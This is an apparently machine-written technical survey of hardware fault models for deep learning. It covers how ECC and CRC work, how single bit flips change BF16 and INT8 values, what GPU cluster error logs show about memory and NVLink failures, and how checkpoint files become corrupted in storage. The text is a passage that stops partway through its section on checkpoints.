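# Realistic Hardware Fault Models for Deep Learning

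## Hardware faults and what a fault model specifies

Computer chips occasionally return wrong values. A memory cell loses its charge, a multiplier gives the wrong product for certain inputs, or a link garbles a signal. A neural network that is training or answering on such hardware can keep running with the wrong value. Engineers worried about these faults long before deep learning, but the scale of current training gives even a rare fault many chances to occur. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that occupy tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks to months.

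Researchers usually study how hardware faults affect a network by corrupting values on purpose, most often by flipping bits (turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse). Some have reported that a few flips are enough to ruin a model. Whether that could happen on a real machine depends on how closely the corruption resembles real hardware faults. A fault model stands in for the physical fault by specifying which values go wrong, when, how often and in what pattern. A poorly chosen fault model can make a network look too sturdy by flipping only harmless bits, or too fragile by flipping thousands of bits at once in memory that would have repaired most of them.

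### Fault, error, failure

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" come from dependability engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can be dormant. For example, a broken transistor in a multiplier produces no error until a program supplies an input whose result depends on that transistor.

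The chain repeats at every level of a machine. An adder that outputs a wrong sum has failed, but for the program that uses the sum, the same event is an external fault. Authors can therefore use different words for the same event without contradicting each other. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering language-model training after failures, uses "error" only for a fault that has reached the software.

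*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) defines three possible outcomes of a fault. A masked fault has no effect on the output, perhaps because the program never uses the corrupted value. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) stops the program or crashes the system. In a silent data corruption (SDC), the program finishes with a wrong output and no sign of an error. For networks that recognise objects, the paper also separates tolerable SDCs, which change the numbers in the last layer but leave the classification or detection intact, from critical ones, which change what the network recognises. Training has no such dividing line, because a wrong gradient enters the model's parameters and every later step builds on them.

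### Physical causes

A transient fault, or soft error, is a one-off disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged. According to *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching wrong results from defective processors, the cause is usually a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging. The particle frees electric charge in the silicon, and the charge collects at a transistor and flips the circuit's state. Such strikes are infrequent at ground level. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues use a figure of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level, and most neutrons pass through without effect.

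Permanent faults are lasting defects, which Tyagi and colleagues trace to defective chips that factory testing misses, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and gradual wear. One form of wear is electromigration, in which current slowly displaces the metal of a wire. The simplest permanent fault is a "stuck-at" fault, where one point in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 regardless of the input.

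Intermittent faults are also lasting defects, but they corrupt results only under some conditions. Many of them occur because a signal arrives late. A signal has to pass through a chain of transistors and reach a storage element before the next tick of the processor's clock, and designers leave some spare time as a margin. Ageing transistors slow the signal, and so does a wire with raised resistance, which is the example given in *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025). When the delay exceeds the margin, the storage element captures a wrong value. Only inputs that use the slow path trigger the fault, and a change in temperature, voltage or clock speed can make it appear or vanish. Tyagi and colleagues add that language-model training stresses hardware enough to activate defects that factory stress tests would probably have missed.

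The labels vary between authors. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for any fault that engineers cannot reliably reproduce, which includes particle strikes. *ITHICA* has only permanent and transient faults, and counts design bugs as permanent. Meta (2025) describes errors in its own AI hardware as static, transient or silent. These labels mix how long a fault lasts with whether anyone notices it, so a particle strike can be both transient and silent.

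Sources also disagree somewhat about which cause matters most. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that radiation dominates the error rates of commercial devices. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Cerberus* that lasting defects in memory chips increasingly outweigh soft errors, because smaller cells vary more in manufacture and wear out sooner. Data-centre operators mostly blame defective devices for silent processor errors. Meta, Google and Alibaba have reported that about one CPU in a thousand produces these errors, according to a summary on the blog Computer Architecture Today. A particle strike is still easier to simulate than a timing defect, since one random bit flip at one random moment represents a strike tolerably well, whereas a timing defect has a fixed location and occurs only under certain conditions.

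### Where a value has protection

A weight in a trained network is a single learned number that is read from disk and later used in a multiplication. On a flash drive, it is protected by an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that allow the drive to find and repair flipped bits. *Architectural Consequences of Radiation Performance in a Flash NAND Device*, a study of memory for spacecraft, reports that flash needs such a code even on the ground because corruption arises in normal operation.

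The weight then moves into the server's main memory. A standard DDR4 server module stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. The memory controller computes the check bits on each write and verifies them on each read. Kim and colleagues point out that because the controller checks only on reads, a value corrupted on its way into memory is stored in its corrupted form. Some memory types add a separate code on the link so that the receiver can detect such errors and request the data again. Makers of cheap or low-power systems often leave out the controller's ECC.

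The GPU stores the weight in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, a data-centre GPU used in many published studies, lists a SECDED code (single-error correction, double-error detection) for the HBM, the shared L2 cache, the smaller L1 caches and the register files that feed the arithmetic units. NVLink, the connection between GPUs, detects errors and resends the affected packets.

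Some on-chip memory is protected only by a parity bit, which can detect a single flip but cannot repair it (NVIDIA, 2023). NVIDIA expects background radiation to cause a low level of these uncorrectable errors in healthy chips, and its diagnostic tool accepts a GPU for return because of them only after more than four have occurred. NVIDIA's current documentation describes memory error recovery for both the H100's generation and the newer Blackwell chips.

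Then the weight enters a tensor core, the circuit that multiplies small matrices, where the protection usually ends. Memory codes protect stored bits and link codes protect bits in transit, but neither checks whether a product is correct. If the multiplier returns a wrong result, the register file computes valid check bits for it, and every later check passes. The scheduling and control circuits are also exposed. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs execute instructions in groups of 32 threads, and that one particle strike on the shared scheduler can corrupt all 32. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), an account of defective GPUs in language-model training at ByteDance, reports that standard ECC and thermal protections fail to catch bit flips in logic.

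A fault model that flips bits in stored weights therefore needs an explanation of how the flips got past the ECC, unlike one that corrupts the output of a multiplication.

### How SECDED works, and where its guarantee ends

A parity bit makes the number of ones in a word even. A single flip makes that number odd, which shows that an error occurred but not which bit flipped. SECDED locates the flipped bit with several overlapping parity checks.

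A small version with four data bits shows the mechanism. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The check bit at position 1 keeps the count of ones even over positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the one at position 2 over 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 over 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit 5 flips, the checks at positions 1 and 4 fail and the check at position 2 passes, so the bit to repair is 1 + 4 = 5. An eighth bit keeps the count of ones even over the whole word.

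If bits 3 and 5 flip together, they cancel out in the first check, while the checks for 2 and 4 fail and point to bit 6, which is correct. The eighth bit prevents a wrong correction. A single flip would have made the parity of the whole word odd, but it is still even, so the decoder changes nothing and reports an uncorrectable error. This safeguard does not work for three flips in bits 3, 5 and 7. Only the first check fails and the parity is odd, exactly as if bit 1 alone had flipped. The decoder therefore flips bit 1, leaving four wrong bits in the word, and reports a successful correction.

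The checks are the rows of a matrix H, and a valid word c satisfies Hc = 0, counting modulo 2. If the memory returns c + e, where e marks the flipped bits, the decoder computes the syndrome H(c + e) = He, which depends only on the flips. A single flip gives one column of H, and since all columns differ, the decoder can identify the flipped bit. Three flips give the sum of three columns, which may equal another column. With four flips, the columns can sum to zero, in which case no check fails.

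Real memories apply the same principle to 64 data bits and 8 check bits. The code is guaranteed to correct any one flip per word and to detect any two. It has no guarantee for three or more flips, although it happens to detect some of those patterns.

Two bit flips in one word can end a job. Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2025) reproduce the log of an H100 machine whose memory reported an uncorrectable double-bit error in November 2024, when a job had been running for almost 23 hours. The job ended eleven seconds later, and the machine accepted no new work for about 19 hours. This was a DUE, and the error-correcting code worked as intended, because losing a job is generally better than corrupting it.

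Three or more bit flips are a realistic concern because flips often do not occur independently. Neighbouring memory cells share driver circuits, and Kim and colleagues report that a defect in one of these circuits can corrupt up to 16 bits of a single access in DDR5 memory, with the figure ranging from about 8 to 32 depending on the design. HBM also has less room for strong error-correcting codes, since it typically carries 2 bytes of redundancy for every 32 bytes of data, half the proportion of an ordinary DDR server module.

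One layer of ECC can make another less effective. Many memory chips now have their own small code, which corrects single-bit flips before the data leaves the chip. When two bits flip, this inner code may wrongly flip a third. *COMET*, a design for coordinating the two layers, puts the chance above 45% on average. Kim and colleagues cite a similar figure and add that the outer SECDED code then miscorrects about 55% of the resulting triple errors. Together, these rates imply that roughly a quarter of double-bit errors become silent corruption, whereas SECDED alone would have reported them all. The DDR5 standard limits the problem by requiring that any miscorrection stay within a small region of the data. Better codes would also help. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) proposes some that cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five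 orders of magnitude compared with SECDED, without more check bits.

### From a failure rate to a waiting time

Engineers express failure rates in FIT, failures in time: the number of failures per billion hours of device operation. Dividing a billion by the FIT rate gives the average wait for one device. Texas Instruments uses the example of 1.9 FIT, which comes to about 526 million hours. For a cluster of N devices the wait shrinks in proportion:

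hours between failures = 10⁹ / (FIT per device × N)

For a cluster of 10,000 devices, the mean time between failures in hours is 100,000 divided by the FIT rate of each device. A device rated at 100 FIT would run for more than a thousand years on average before failing, but a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure somewhere every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Emer (2005), in lecture notes on processor reliability that predate large GPU clusters, gave typical design goals of 1,000 years between silent corruptions and 10 to 25 years between detected unrecoverable errors. Ten thousand processors that exactly met those goals would produce a silent corruption every 37 days and a detected unrecoverable error every 9 to 22 hours.

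The formula assumes that all devices fail independently and at the same constant rate. These assumptions don't hold very well. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* describes a failure rate that starts high, drops quickly, stays flat through a product's useful life and climbs again with wear. Defects also concentrate in a few devices. If ten GPUs out of 10,000 each compute wrongly once a day and the rest are sound, the fleet average is about 42,000 FIT per device. That average fits neither the faulty GPUs nor the sound ones, and the remedy is to find and remove the ten faulty ones. FIT suits particle strikes, which hit devices more or less evenly, much better than it suits defects.

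Many simulation studies use a different measure, the bit error rate, which is the share of stored bits that the experimenter flips. This measure has no time component. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a bit error rate of one in a billion means 112 flips present at the same time. To estimate how often a real machine would reach that state, one has to know how often flips occur, how many the ECC corrects, and how long the rest stay in memory before the program overwrites or reloads them.

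### What one flipped bit does to a number

The harm a bit flip does depends on which bit flips and on the number format. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction M (the mantissa). For ordinary values, the number is ±2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128). The value 0.5 has E = 126 and M = 0, and single-bit flips change it as follows.

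| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5039 |

Only one of the sixteen possible flips, the one in the highest exponent bit, makes the value enormous. Six of the eight exponent flips shrink it towards zero, which may barely affect a network if it happens to a single weight. But every BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, and most weights in a trained network are far smaller than that, so nearly all of them are vulnerable to the same flip. For numbers from 1 up to 2, that flip produces infinity or "not a number", which tends to spread through every later calculation but is easy to test for. FP16, another 16-bit format, has a shorter exponent, so its worst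 case is milder. The same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

Eight-bit integers, which many systems use to run trained models efficiently, have no exponent. Their bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so a single flip can move a value by at most 128 steps. If the steps span a range from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 is at about step 64, and the worst flip moves it to −64, or about −0.5, which is wrong but still a plausible weight. A bad flip can do more damage in the scale factor that converts steps back into real numbers, because this is often a floating-point number that thousands of weights share, so the flip changes all of them.

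Two experiments can therefore have the same bit error rate but corrupt their networks in very different ways. For this reason, Tyagi and colleagues explicitly include the bit pattern in their fault model instead of treating all flips as equal.

### The questions a fault model answers

Whether its authors spell it out or not, every fault model contains an answer to six questions:

1. Where does the corruption occur: in a memory cell, a register or an arithmetic unit, or, in software terms, in a weight, an activation (an intermediate result) or a gradient?
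2. When does it occur, and at what stage of training or inference?
3. How long does it persist: for one operation, until something overwrites the value, or for the life of the device?
4. How many values does one fault corrupt?
5. Which bits change, or what value replaces the correct one?
6. Does the corruption depend on the data the hardware is processing?

*AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing a network between small accelerators, answers most of these explicitly. It covers weights and activations during inference, includes only transient faults, and flips the least significant bits of integer values. The paper calls these scenarios realistic, but the restriction to low-order bits is hard to accept, because a neutron is no more likely to flip a low-order bit than a high-order one. In an eight-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step and flipping the highest changes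 it by 128, so the restriction excludes most of the damage that a random strike could do.

It is also easy to assume that a fault corrupts fewer values than it does. A flip in one stored weight changes one number, but that number is used in many multiplications. A strike on a GPU's scheduler changes up to 32 results at once. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore inject both single flips and faults that replace a result in all 32 threads of a group with random values or zeros.

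Tyagi and colleagues describe each fault with seven parameters. Three specify where it occurs by giving the GPU in the cluster, the layer of the network, and the kind of tensor (an array of numbers, such as the activations or the gradients). Two more specify the training step at which corruption begins and the share of later steps it affects, which is 1 for a permanent fault and low for an intermittent one. The last two specify the proportion of values corrupted within a block and the bits that flip, which the group drew from simulations of the H100's circuits.

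Even in this model, the answer to the sixth question is partly random. The bit patterns come from circuits that processed real training data, but the steps in which the defect occurs are chosen at random. Real defects depend more on the input. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that devices that pass general stress tests often fail on specific training data. A defect that always causes errors on the same inputs can have the same average error rate as a random one but affect the network differently, because its errors are concentrated in particular examples or operations rather than spread across the run.

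## Memory and link errors in the logs of GPU clusters

When an NVIDIA GPU detects an error, its driver usually writes a line to the server's system log with a numeric code, called an XID, for the type of error. Cluster operators keep these logs for years, which makes them the largest body of evidence on how GPUs fail in normal use. The logs are a good guide to how often memory and links go wrong, but they contain only detected errors, so they can't reliably show how often a neural network computes with a wrong value.

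### The Delta study

The most detailed study is of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that runs scientific and machine-learning jobs. The study has two versions, and their figures differ. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) covers 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs, mostly with data from January 2022 to May 2024. The newer version, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025), leaves out the A40s and the test phase before October 2022. It covers 448 A100s and 608 H100s up to March 2025, for a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours.

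The group used the same method in both. It searched the logs for XID codes that signal serious problems and merged identical lines from one GPU if they came within five seconds of each other. It then matched the errors with the job scheduler's records and attributed a job's failure to a GPU error if the error came at most 20 seconds before the job failed.

The first version's best-known finding is that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. Memory produced one error per 26,093 hours of server operation, and the other components together produced one per 800 hours. This comparison excluded 38,905 "uncontained" memory errors because 99% of them came from a single GPU. In one case, such an error persisted for 17 days before anyone cleared it. Including these errors reverses the ranking, because memory then produces one error every 108 hours and is about seven times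 less reliable than the other components combined. Excluding them is reasonable, since one broken GPU doesn't show how reliable the others are.

The newer version gives these figures for normal operation:

| Type of error | A100: errors | A100: hours between errors, per server | H100: errors | H100: hours between errors, per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit | 8,863 | 257 | 1,737 | 307 |
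| GPU system processor | 3,857 | 590 | 3 | 177,536 |
| NVLink | 1,922 | 1,185 | 0 | – |
| Power management connection | 77 | 29,570 | 0 | – |
| GPU unreachable | 10 | 227,668 | 0 | – |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 66,967 | 24 | 22,192 |

The first row is a weak measure of hardware quality because a bug in a user's program can trigger the same error by requesting an invalid address from the memory management unit, which translates addresses. The GPU system processor is a small chip that takes over work from the driver. Its errors are timeouts, sometimes caused by firmware bugs, and they make the GPU unusable but do not corrupt calculations.

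Excluding the first row, memory had fewer errors than other hardware and links in the older A100s (34 against 5,866), but more in the newer H100s (24 against 3).

On average, each H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours (about 11,300 FIT), and each A100 had one every 283,271 hours (about 3,500 FIT). Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to memory capacity, because an H100 on Delta has 96 GB and an A100 has 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors is only about a quarter shorter. In the H100s' first months, the group counted ten double-bit errors and five cases in which a GPU could not replace a faulty row of memory, which normally happens only when the spare rows have run out. They later counted eight such cases, and the operators replaced two H100s because of memory faults. No A100 ran out of spare rows in normal operation.

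The factor of 3.2 is uncertain, partly because the counts are small. The driver's "uncorrectable" category also includes repeated single-bit errors at one address, each of which the ECC had repaired. The group inferred that 33 of the A100s' 34 errors were of this kind, compared with 7 of the H100s' 24. In addition, the H100 data cover only 146 days near the start of the machines' life, when weak parts tend to fail, whereas the A100s had been through that phase before counting began. During Delta's test phase, errors of all types were about ten times as frequent as they were later.

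Another fleet of H100s had a lower rate of memory errors. *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for protecting networks against such errors, cites Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Uncorrectable memory errors interrupted that run 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours. That is one interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours, about the same as the error rate of Delta's A100s. Meta counted only errors that stopped the job, but it probably missed few because all the GPUs were working on the same job.

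### Link errors and retries

To detect damaged packets between the GPUs in a server, NVLink uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the packet's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial M(x), with arithmetic modulo 2, and divides by a fixed polynomial G(x) of degree r. It appends the remainder to the packet:

R(x) = xʳ M(x) mod G(x)

The transmitted polynomial, xʳ M(x) + R(x), is then divisible by G(x). If bits flip in transit, the receiver gets this polynomial plus an error polynomial E(x), and dividing by G(x) leaves the remainder E(x) mod G(x). Like the syndrome in SECDED, this remainder depends only on which bits flipped. A nonzero remainder shows that the packet is damaged, and the sender retransmits from the last good packet. With a suitable G(x), the check catches every burst of flips up to r bits long and misses about one in 2ʳ random corruptions.

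A bit flip during transfer over a link almost always delays the transfer without corrupting the data, but the link's error check does not catch a value that was already wrong before it was sent.

Delta's A100s had one link error every 11 hours across the whole system, and 42% of these errors spread to at least one other GPU in the same server. Of the 80 jobs that encountered a link error, 43 failed. The paper's first version reported 23 failures among 35 jobs. Cui and colleagues credited successful retries for the jobs that survived, but noted that some of the affected links may have been idle at the time.

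The H100s logged no NVLink errors. The group checked that the links were switched on, and suggests that better hardware and drivers may be the reason, or that the driver may have changed what it logs. NVLink errors still occur on the next generation of GPUs, the B200. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days of language model training on a cluster of 504 B200s, where NVLink caused 5 of the 17 failures and memory caused 2. In the older ByteDance clusters that Lablup uses for comparison, memory errors made up 38.9% of failures and NVLink only 1.7%. Because Lablup recorded only 17 failures and used a different monitoring system, the comparison doesn't establish that links have overtaken memory as the main problem.

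Links between servers fail as well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's figure that 0.057% of the links between a server's network card and its first switch fail each month. A job using 3,000 such links would lose one or two a month.

### What happens after an uncorrectable memory error

Older GPUs needed a reset after any uncorrectable memory error. The A100 and H100 can often continue, and NVIDIA lists the same recovery features for Blackwell. Cui and colleagues describe the sequence:

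1. A program reads a word from memory, and the ECC finds two flipped bits. A repeated single-bit error at the same address also starts the process.
2. The GPU tries to contain the error by terminating the processes that use the faulty address, so that the bad data cannot reach other programs.
3. The driver takes the affected page of memory out of use. This step, dynamic page offlining, needs no reset.
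4. The driver marks the faulty row for replacement. At the next reset, the hardware redirects the row's address to a spare row. A GPU supports up to 512 such remappings, and the attempt fails if no suitable spare is left.

On the H100s, row remapping succeeded in 59% of cases. In another 33%, it failed, but containment worked and the GPU remained usable. In the remaining 8%, containment also failed and the GPU needed a reset. The newer version adds the first two figures and reports that the mechanisms "alleviated" 92% of uncorrectable errors. The first version gave a figure of 70.6% for the A40s and A100s, and described it as reducing the impact on applications.

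The job records don't support that description. In the newer version, every job that encountered an uncorrectable memory error failed. These included all five H100 jobs with a double-bit error and all ten jobs, across both GPU models, with a successfully contained error. In the first version, nine of ten jobs with a double-bit error failed. The numbers are small, but they fit the design of containment, which kills the affected program and spares the GPU and any other programs running on it.

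An example from November 2024 shows the benefit of error containment. An H100 job had been running for almost 13 hours when the GPU detected and contained an uncorrectable error. The job failed seven seconds later, and the server was back in service after about two minutes. Five days earlier, the double-bit error in Kalbarczyk and Iyer's log had taken the same server out of service for 19 hours.

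### Errors return to the same places

A server typically has two such errors within a week. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares Delta with two other supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, over 67.8 million GPU-hours. It uses the GPUs' internal error counters, which include repaired single-bit errors that Delta's system logs leave out. Only about 5% of the GPUs on Delta and Perlmutter had any single-bit errors. Double-bit errors affected 2 of 849 GPUs on Delta, 68 of 2,240 on Polaris and 35 of 7,604 on Perlmutter.

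The errors also came in bursts. Polaris had 39,837 double-bit errors in 259 days, 39,144 of them on a single day in October 2023. Delta had 65% of its single-bit errors on one day in August 2023. These bursts explain much of the study's most striking result, a more than thousandfold difference in error rates between clusters. Polaris had about 2,600 times as many double-bit errors per GPU per day as Delta. But if each burst in the log counts as one event, Polaris had 44 events and Delta had 2, and the ratio of events per GPU-hour is only about 11.

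Most affected GPUs on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks, and none had them all year. Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between errors and temperature, power or utilisation.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 GPUs of the older V100 model, showed similar clustering. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, counted 295 double-bit errors in almost two and a half years. The errors occurred on only 112 different GPUs, compared with about 293 if they had struck at random, and one GPU had a tenth of them. When a GPU had more than one error, the median gap between them was 20 hours.

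To look for causes, the group excluded repeats within five days and compared the remaining errors with normal operation. Power draw had swung more widely in the 15 minutes before an error, by 33 watts on average, while temperature seemed to matter little. Oles and colleagues infer that minutes or even tens of minutes can pass before corruption is detected, because the ECC checks a word only when a program reads it. They also tried to predict errors, and the results suggest that some chips are weak from the start. Their model scored 0.53 on all GPUs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.84 on GPUs with an earlier double-bit error.

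Two studies with Huawei's participation examined errors within the memory chips. HBM stores data in banks, which are grids of rows and columns. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers errors from more than 60,000 HBM2 chips in nineteen data centres over two years. Just 808 chips had 466 million corrected errors, and 229 chips had 3,334 uncorrectable errors that required immediate action. The corrected errors came from only 10,817 memory locations, an average of about 43,000 per location. Particle strikes would hardly hit the same spot that often, so most of these errors must come from lasting defects.

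Half of the faulty banks had errors in a single location. In another 29% the errors lined up along columns, and in 5% along rows. Wu and colleagues suspect the vertical wires that connect the chip's stacked layers, since a broken wire can look like a faulty column. After one uncorrectable error in a bank, the next came less than an hour later in 83% of cases.

Gu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined over 80,000 HBM devices in clusters that train large models in *Cordial*. They classified only banks with serious uncorrectable errors and found that errors clustered by row more often than by column. In 68% of these banks, the errors formed one cluster of neighbouring rows, and in another 10% they formed two. Whole-column failures made up 7%. These results probably differ from those of Wu and colleagues partly because the earlier study also included banks with only corrected errors. The categories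 also differ, because a block of adjacent faulty rows doesn't fit the earlier study's single-row or two-row patterns.

Earlier failures nearby predict a row's failure better than the row's own history does. Over 95% of the failing rows had shown no earlier error of any kind, but new failures tended to appear near old ones. Gu and colleagues found the strongest statistical association within a distance of 128 rows.

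### Independent flips in simulation

Many simulations produce the wrong mix of errors because they assume that every stored bit flips independently with the same probability. The assumption is still convenient for comparing error-correcting codes.

A SECDED word has 72 bits. If each bit flips independently with a small probability p, the chance of exactly one flip in a word is about 72p, and the chance of exactly two is about 2,556p², because there are 2,556 ways to choose two bits out of 72. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, there would be 28 million words with a single flip for every word with two. Wu and colleagues instead found 10,817 locations with corrected errors and 2,192 with serious uncorrectable ones, a ratio of about five to one. If each location is treated as one word, independent flips would produce that ratio only at a bit error rate of around 0.6%. A third of all words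 in memory would then contain an error, and no computer could run in that state.

If a simulation flips bits independently at a realistically low rate with ECC on, practically no flips reach the neural network, and the simulation misses the multi-bit faults that occur in real memory. Particle strikes don't fully justify assuming independent flips either, since Sullivan and colleagues found that multi-bit errors under a neutron beam also followed the memory's structure.

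A simulation closer to the field data would put a fault in one bank of one GPU, affecting a single location, a column or a block of rows, and keep it there until the GPU is reset or replaced. It would apply the ECC to each word the program reads. Most reads of faulty words would return a repaired value or end the job. The network would receive a wrong value only where the ECC failed to catch three or more flips in one word. The simulation would also have to identify which weights are in the affected rows, which isn't obvious because memory controllers spread neighbouring addresses over many banks.

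### What the logs leave out

Silent errors, by definition, never appear in an error log, so a clean log does not show that the results were correct. Corrected errors are often missing too. Delta's system logs leave out isolated single-bit errors, and Polaris recorded only double-bit errors. Delta's H100s use HBM3 memory, and *RangeGuard* points out that an error-correcting code inside HBM3 chips repairs many errors before the GPU can count them.

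Some faults produce no XID code. Lablup lists failures of network cards and optical cables, and slowdowns of the connection between GPU and server. Its operators also repeatedly excluded servers that had become slow but had not failed, which they noticed only by comparing speeds across sessions. On Delta, 36 servers locked up in a way that can prevent the driver from logging anything.

Repeated errors from one fault can also inflate the counts in logs. Summit recorded 35,791 failures to retire a faulty memory page, but 73% came from a single job, apparently because its program kept accessing the same bad page.

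For the errors they record, the logs in these studies give times and at best addresses. They don't show which bits flipped or what the memory held, so we can't tell from them how much a value changed. In most cases the change would not affect the model, because a detected double-bit error normally kills the job and training resumes from the last checkpoint. A simulation that uses the rate of logged double-bit errors as the rate of corrupted weights is therefore mostly counting errors that restart the job without corrupting the model.

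## Corruption in storage and checkpoint files

After a detected memory error stops a training job, the job resumes from its last checkpoint, a file that holds the model's weights and the rest of the training state. Recovery depends on that file being intact. *CodeNet* (2019), a method for training networks on unreliable processors, assumes that checkpointing is free of errors and notes that most of the literature does the same. Storage is fairly reliable, but when it fails it tends to damage whole blocks of a file, and the usual checks miss some of the damage.

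### How stored data goes wrong

Flash memory stores bits as electric charge. The charge leaks over time, reading one part of a chip disturbs nearby cells, and repeated erasing wears cells out. *KVNAND* (2025), a design for running language models inside flash chips, considers all three problems. Wear matters little for weights, because a device writes them once and then only reads them. This leaves plenty of write cycles for refreshing pages disturbed by repeated reads.

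Scratches and other flaws can make sectors of a magnetic disk unreadable. Disks and flash drives use error-correcting codes against physical decay, and a drive that can't repair the data normally reports a failed read, which signals that the program needs another copy.

Silent corruption often comes from firmware bugs. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (2008) that disks and their controllers run hundreds of thousands of lines of firmware. Bugs in this code can cause torn writes, in which only part of a block reaches the disk; misdirected writes, in which the block lands in the wrong place and overwrites other data; and lost writes, in which the drive confirms a write it never carried out. Faulty adapters, controllers and memory can also garble data on its way to or from the disk.

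The storage systems in that study kept a checksum with every 4 KB block, which catches most garbled data. The checksum doesn't catch a lost write, because the old block and its checksum are still there and still match. The systems therefore also recorded which file each block belonged to and its position in that file, and checked this information when reading the block.

A 4 KB block holds 2,048 weights in BF16. If a write to the block is lost, the block keeps its old data, which is then read as weights. If the old data comes from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, the damage may be negligible, since weights usually change little between saves. Leftover text would be much worse, because any two lower-case letters read as a BF16 number give a value above 10²⁰. A realistic fault model for storage would therefore replace whole blocks with stale or unrelated data, whereas most simulations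 flip scattered bits.

### Field studies of disks and flash drives

The 2008 study covers hardware that is long out of date, but it shows how silent corruption is distributed. It followed 1.53 million disks in NetApp storage systems for 41 months from January 2004. About 400,000 blocks on 3,855 disks failed their checksums. This affected 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065% of the enterprise disks. Errors that the disks themselves detected affected 9.5% of nearline disks per year, compared with 0.47% for checksum mismatches. Lost writes and other errors that a checksum misses were rarer than checksum mismatches.

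As with GPU memory, a few devices had most of the errors. More than half of all mismatches were on 1% of the corrupt disks. The median corrupt disk had 3 bad blocks, and the worst had 33,000. Bad blocks were often adjacent. In one storage system, 92 disks developed mismatches, which Bairavasundaram and colleagues take as a sign of a faulty shared component, such as an adapter or a controller.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, measured corruption in its stored data in 2007. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), it wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 servers over six months and found 128 MB of permanently corrupted data, with 500 errors on 100 servers. If those errors account for all the damage, there was one error for every 194 terabytes, and each corrupted about 256 KB on average. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. At CERN's rate, about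 one in 1,400 copies of it would contain an error, which would affect about 128,000 weights. Today's rate could be quite different, but an average bit error rate is misleading when nearly all copies are perfect and a few have a large damaged region.

Field data on flash drives mostly cover errors that the drive reports. Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant (2016), in *Flash Reliability in Production*, studied ten drive models over six years in Google's data centres. Between 20% and 63% of drives in the eight older models had at least one uncorrectable error in their first four years, as did 86% or more in the two newer models. These errors can cause data loss, but they don't silently corrupt a model's weights.

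*A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues, 2020) appears to contain the newest public count of silent write errors across a fleet. It covers almost 1.4 million NetApp flash drives over 30 months, up to May 2019. Customers replaced 0.22% of the drives per year. Suspected lost writes, a category that also includes misdirected and otherwise corrupted writes, caused 13.5% of the replacements, or about one per 4,300 drives per year. The true rate could be higher, because the system replaced a drive for this reason only if it had several such errors and no other drive had any, so the count omits isolated errors. It could also be lower, because software outside the drive may have caused some of the errors.

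NetApp's systems detected these errors with extra checks and could usually rebuild the data from other drives. A server without such checks would have returned the bad blocks to the program reading them.

### From GPU memory to storage and back

A checkpoint starts as numbers in GPU memory. The training program copies them to the server's main memory, and a software library arranges them in a file. By default, PyTorch computes a 32-bit CRC, which users can turn off, for each record it saves. NVLink applies the same type of check to its packets.

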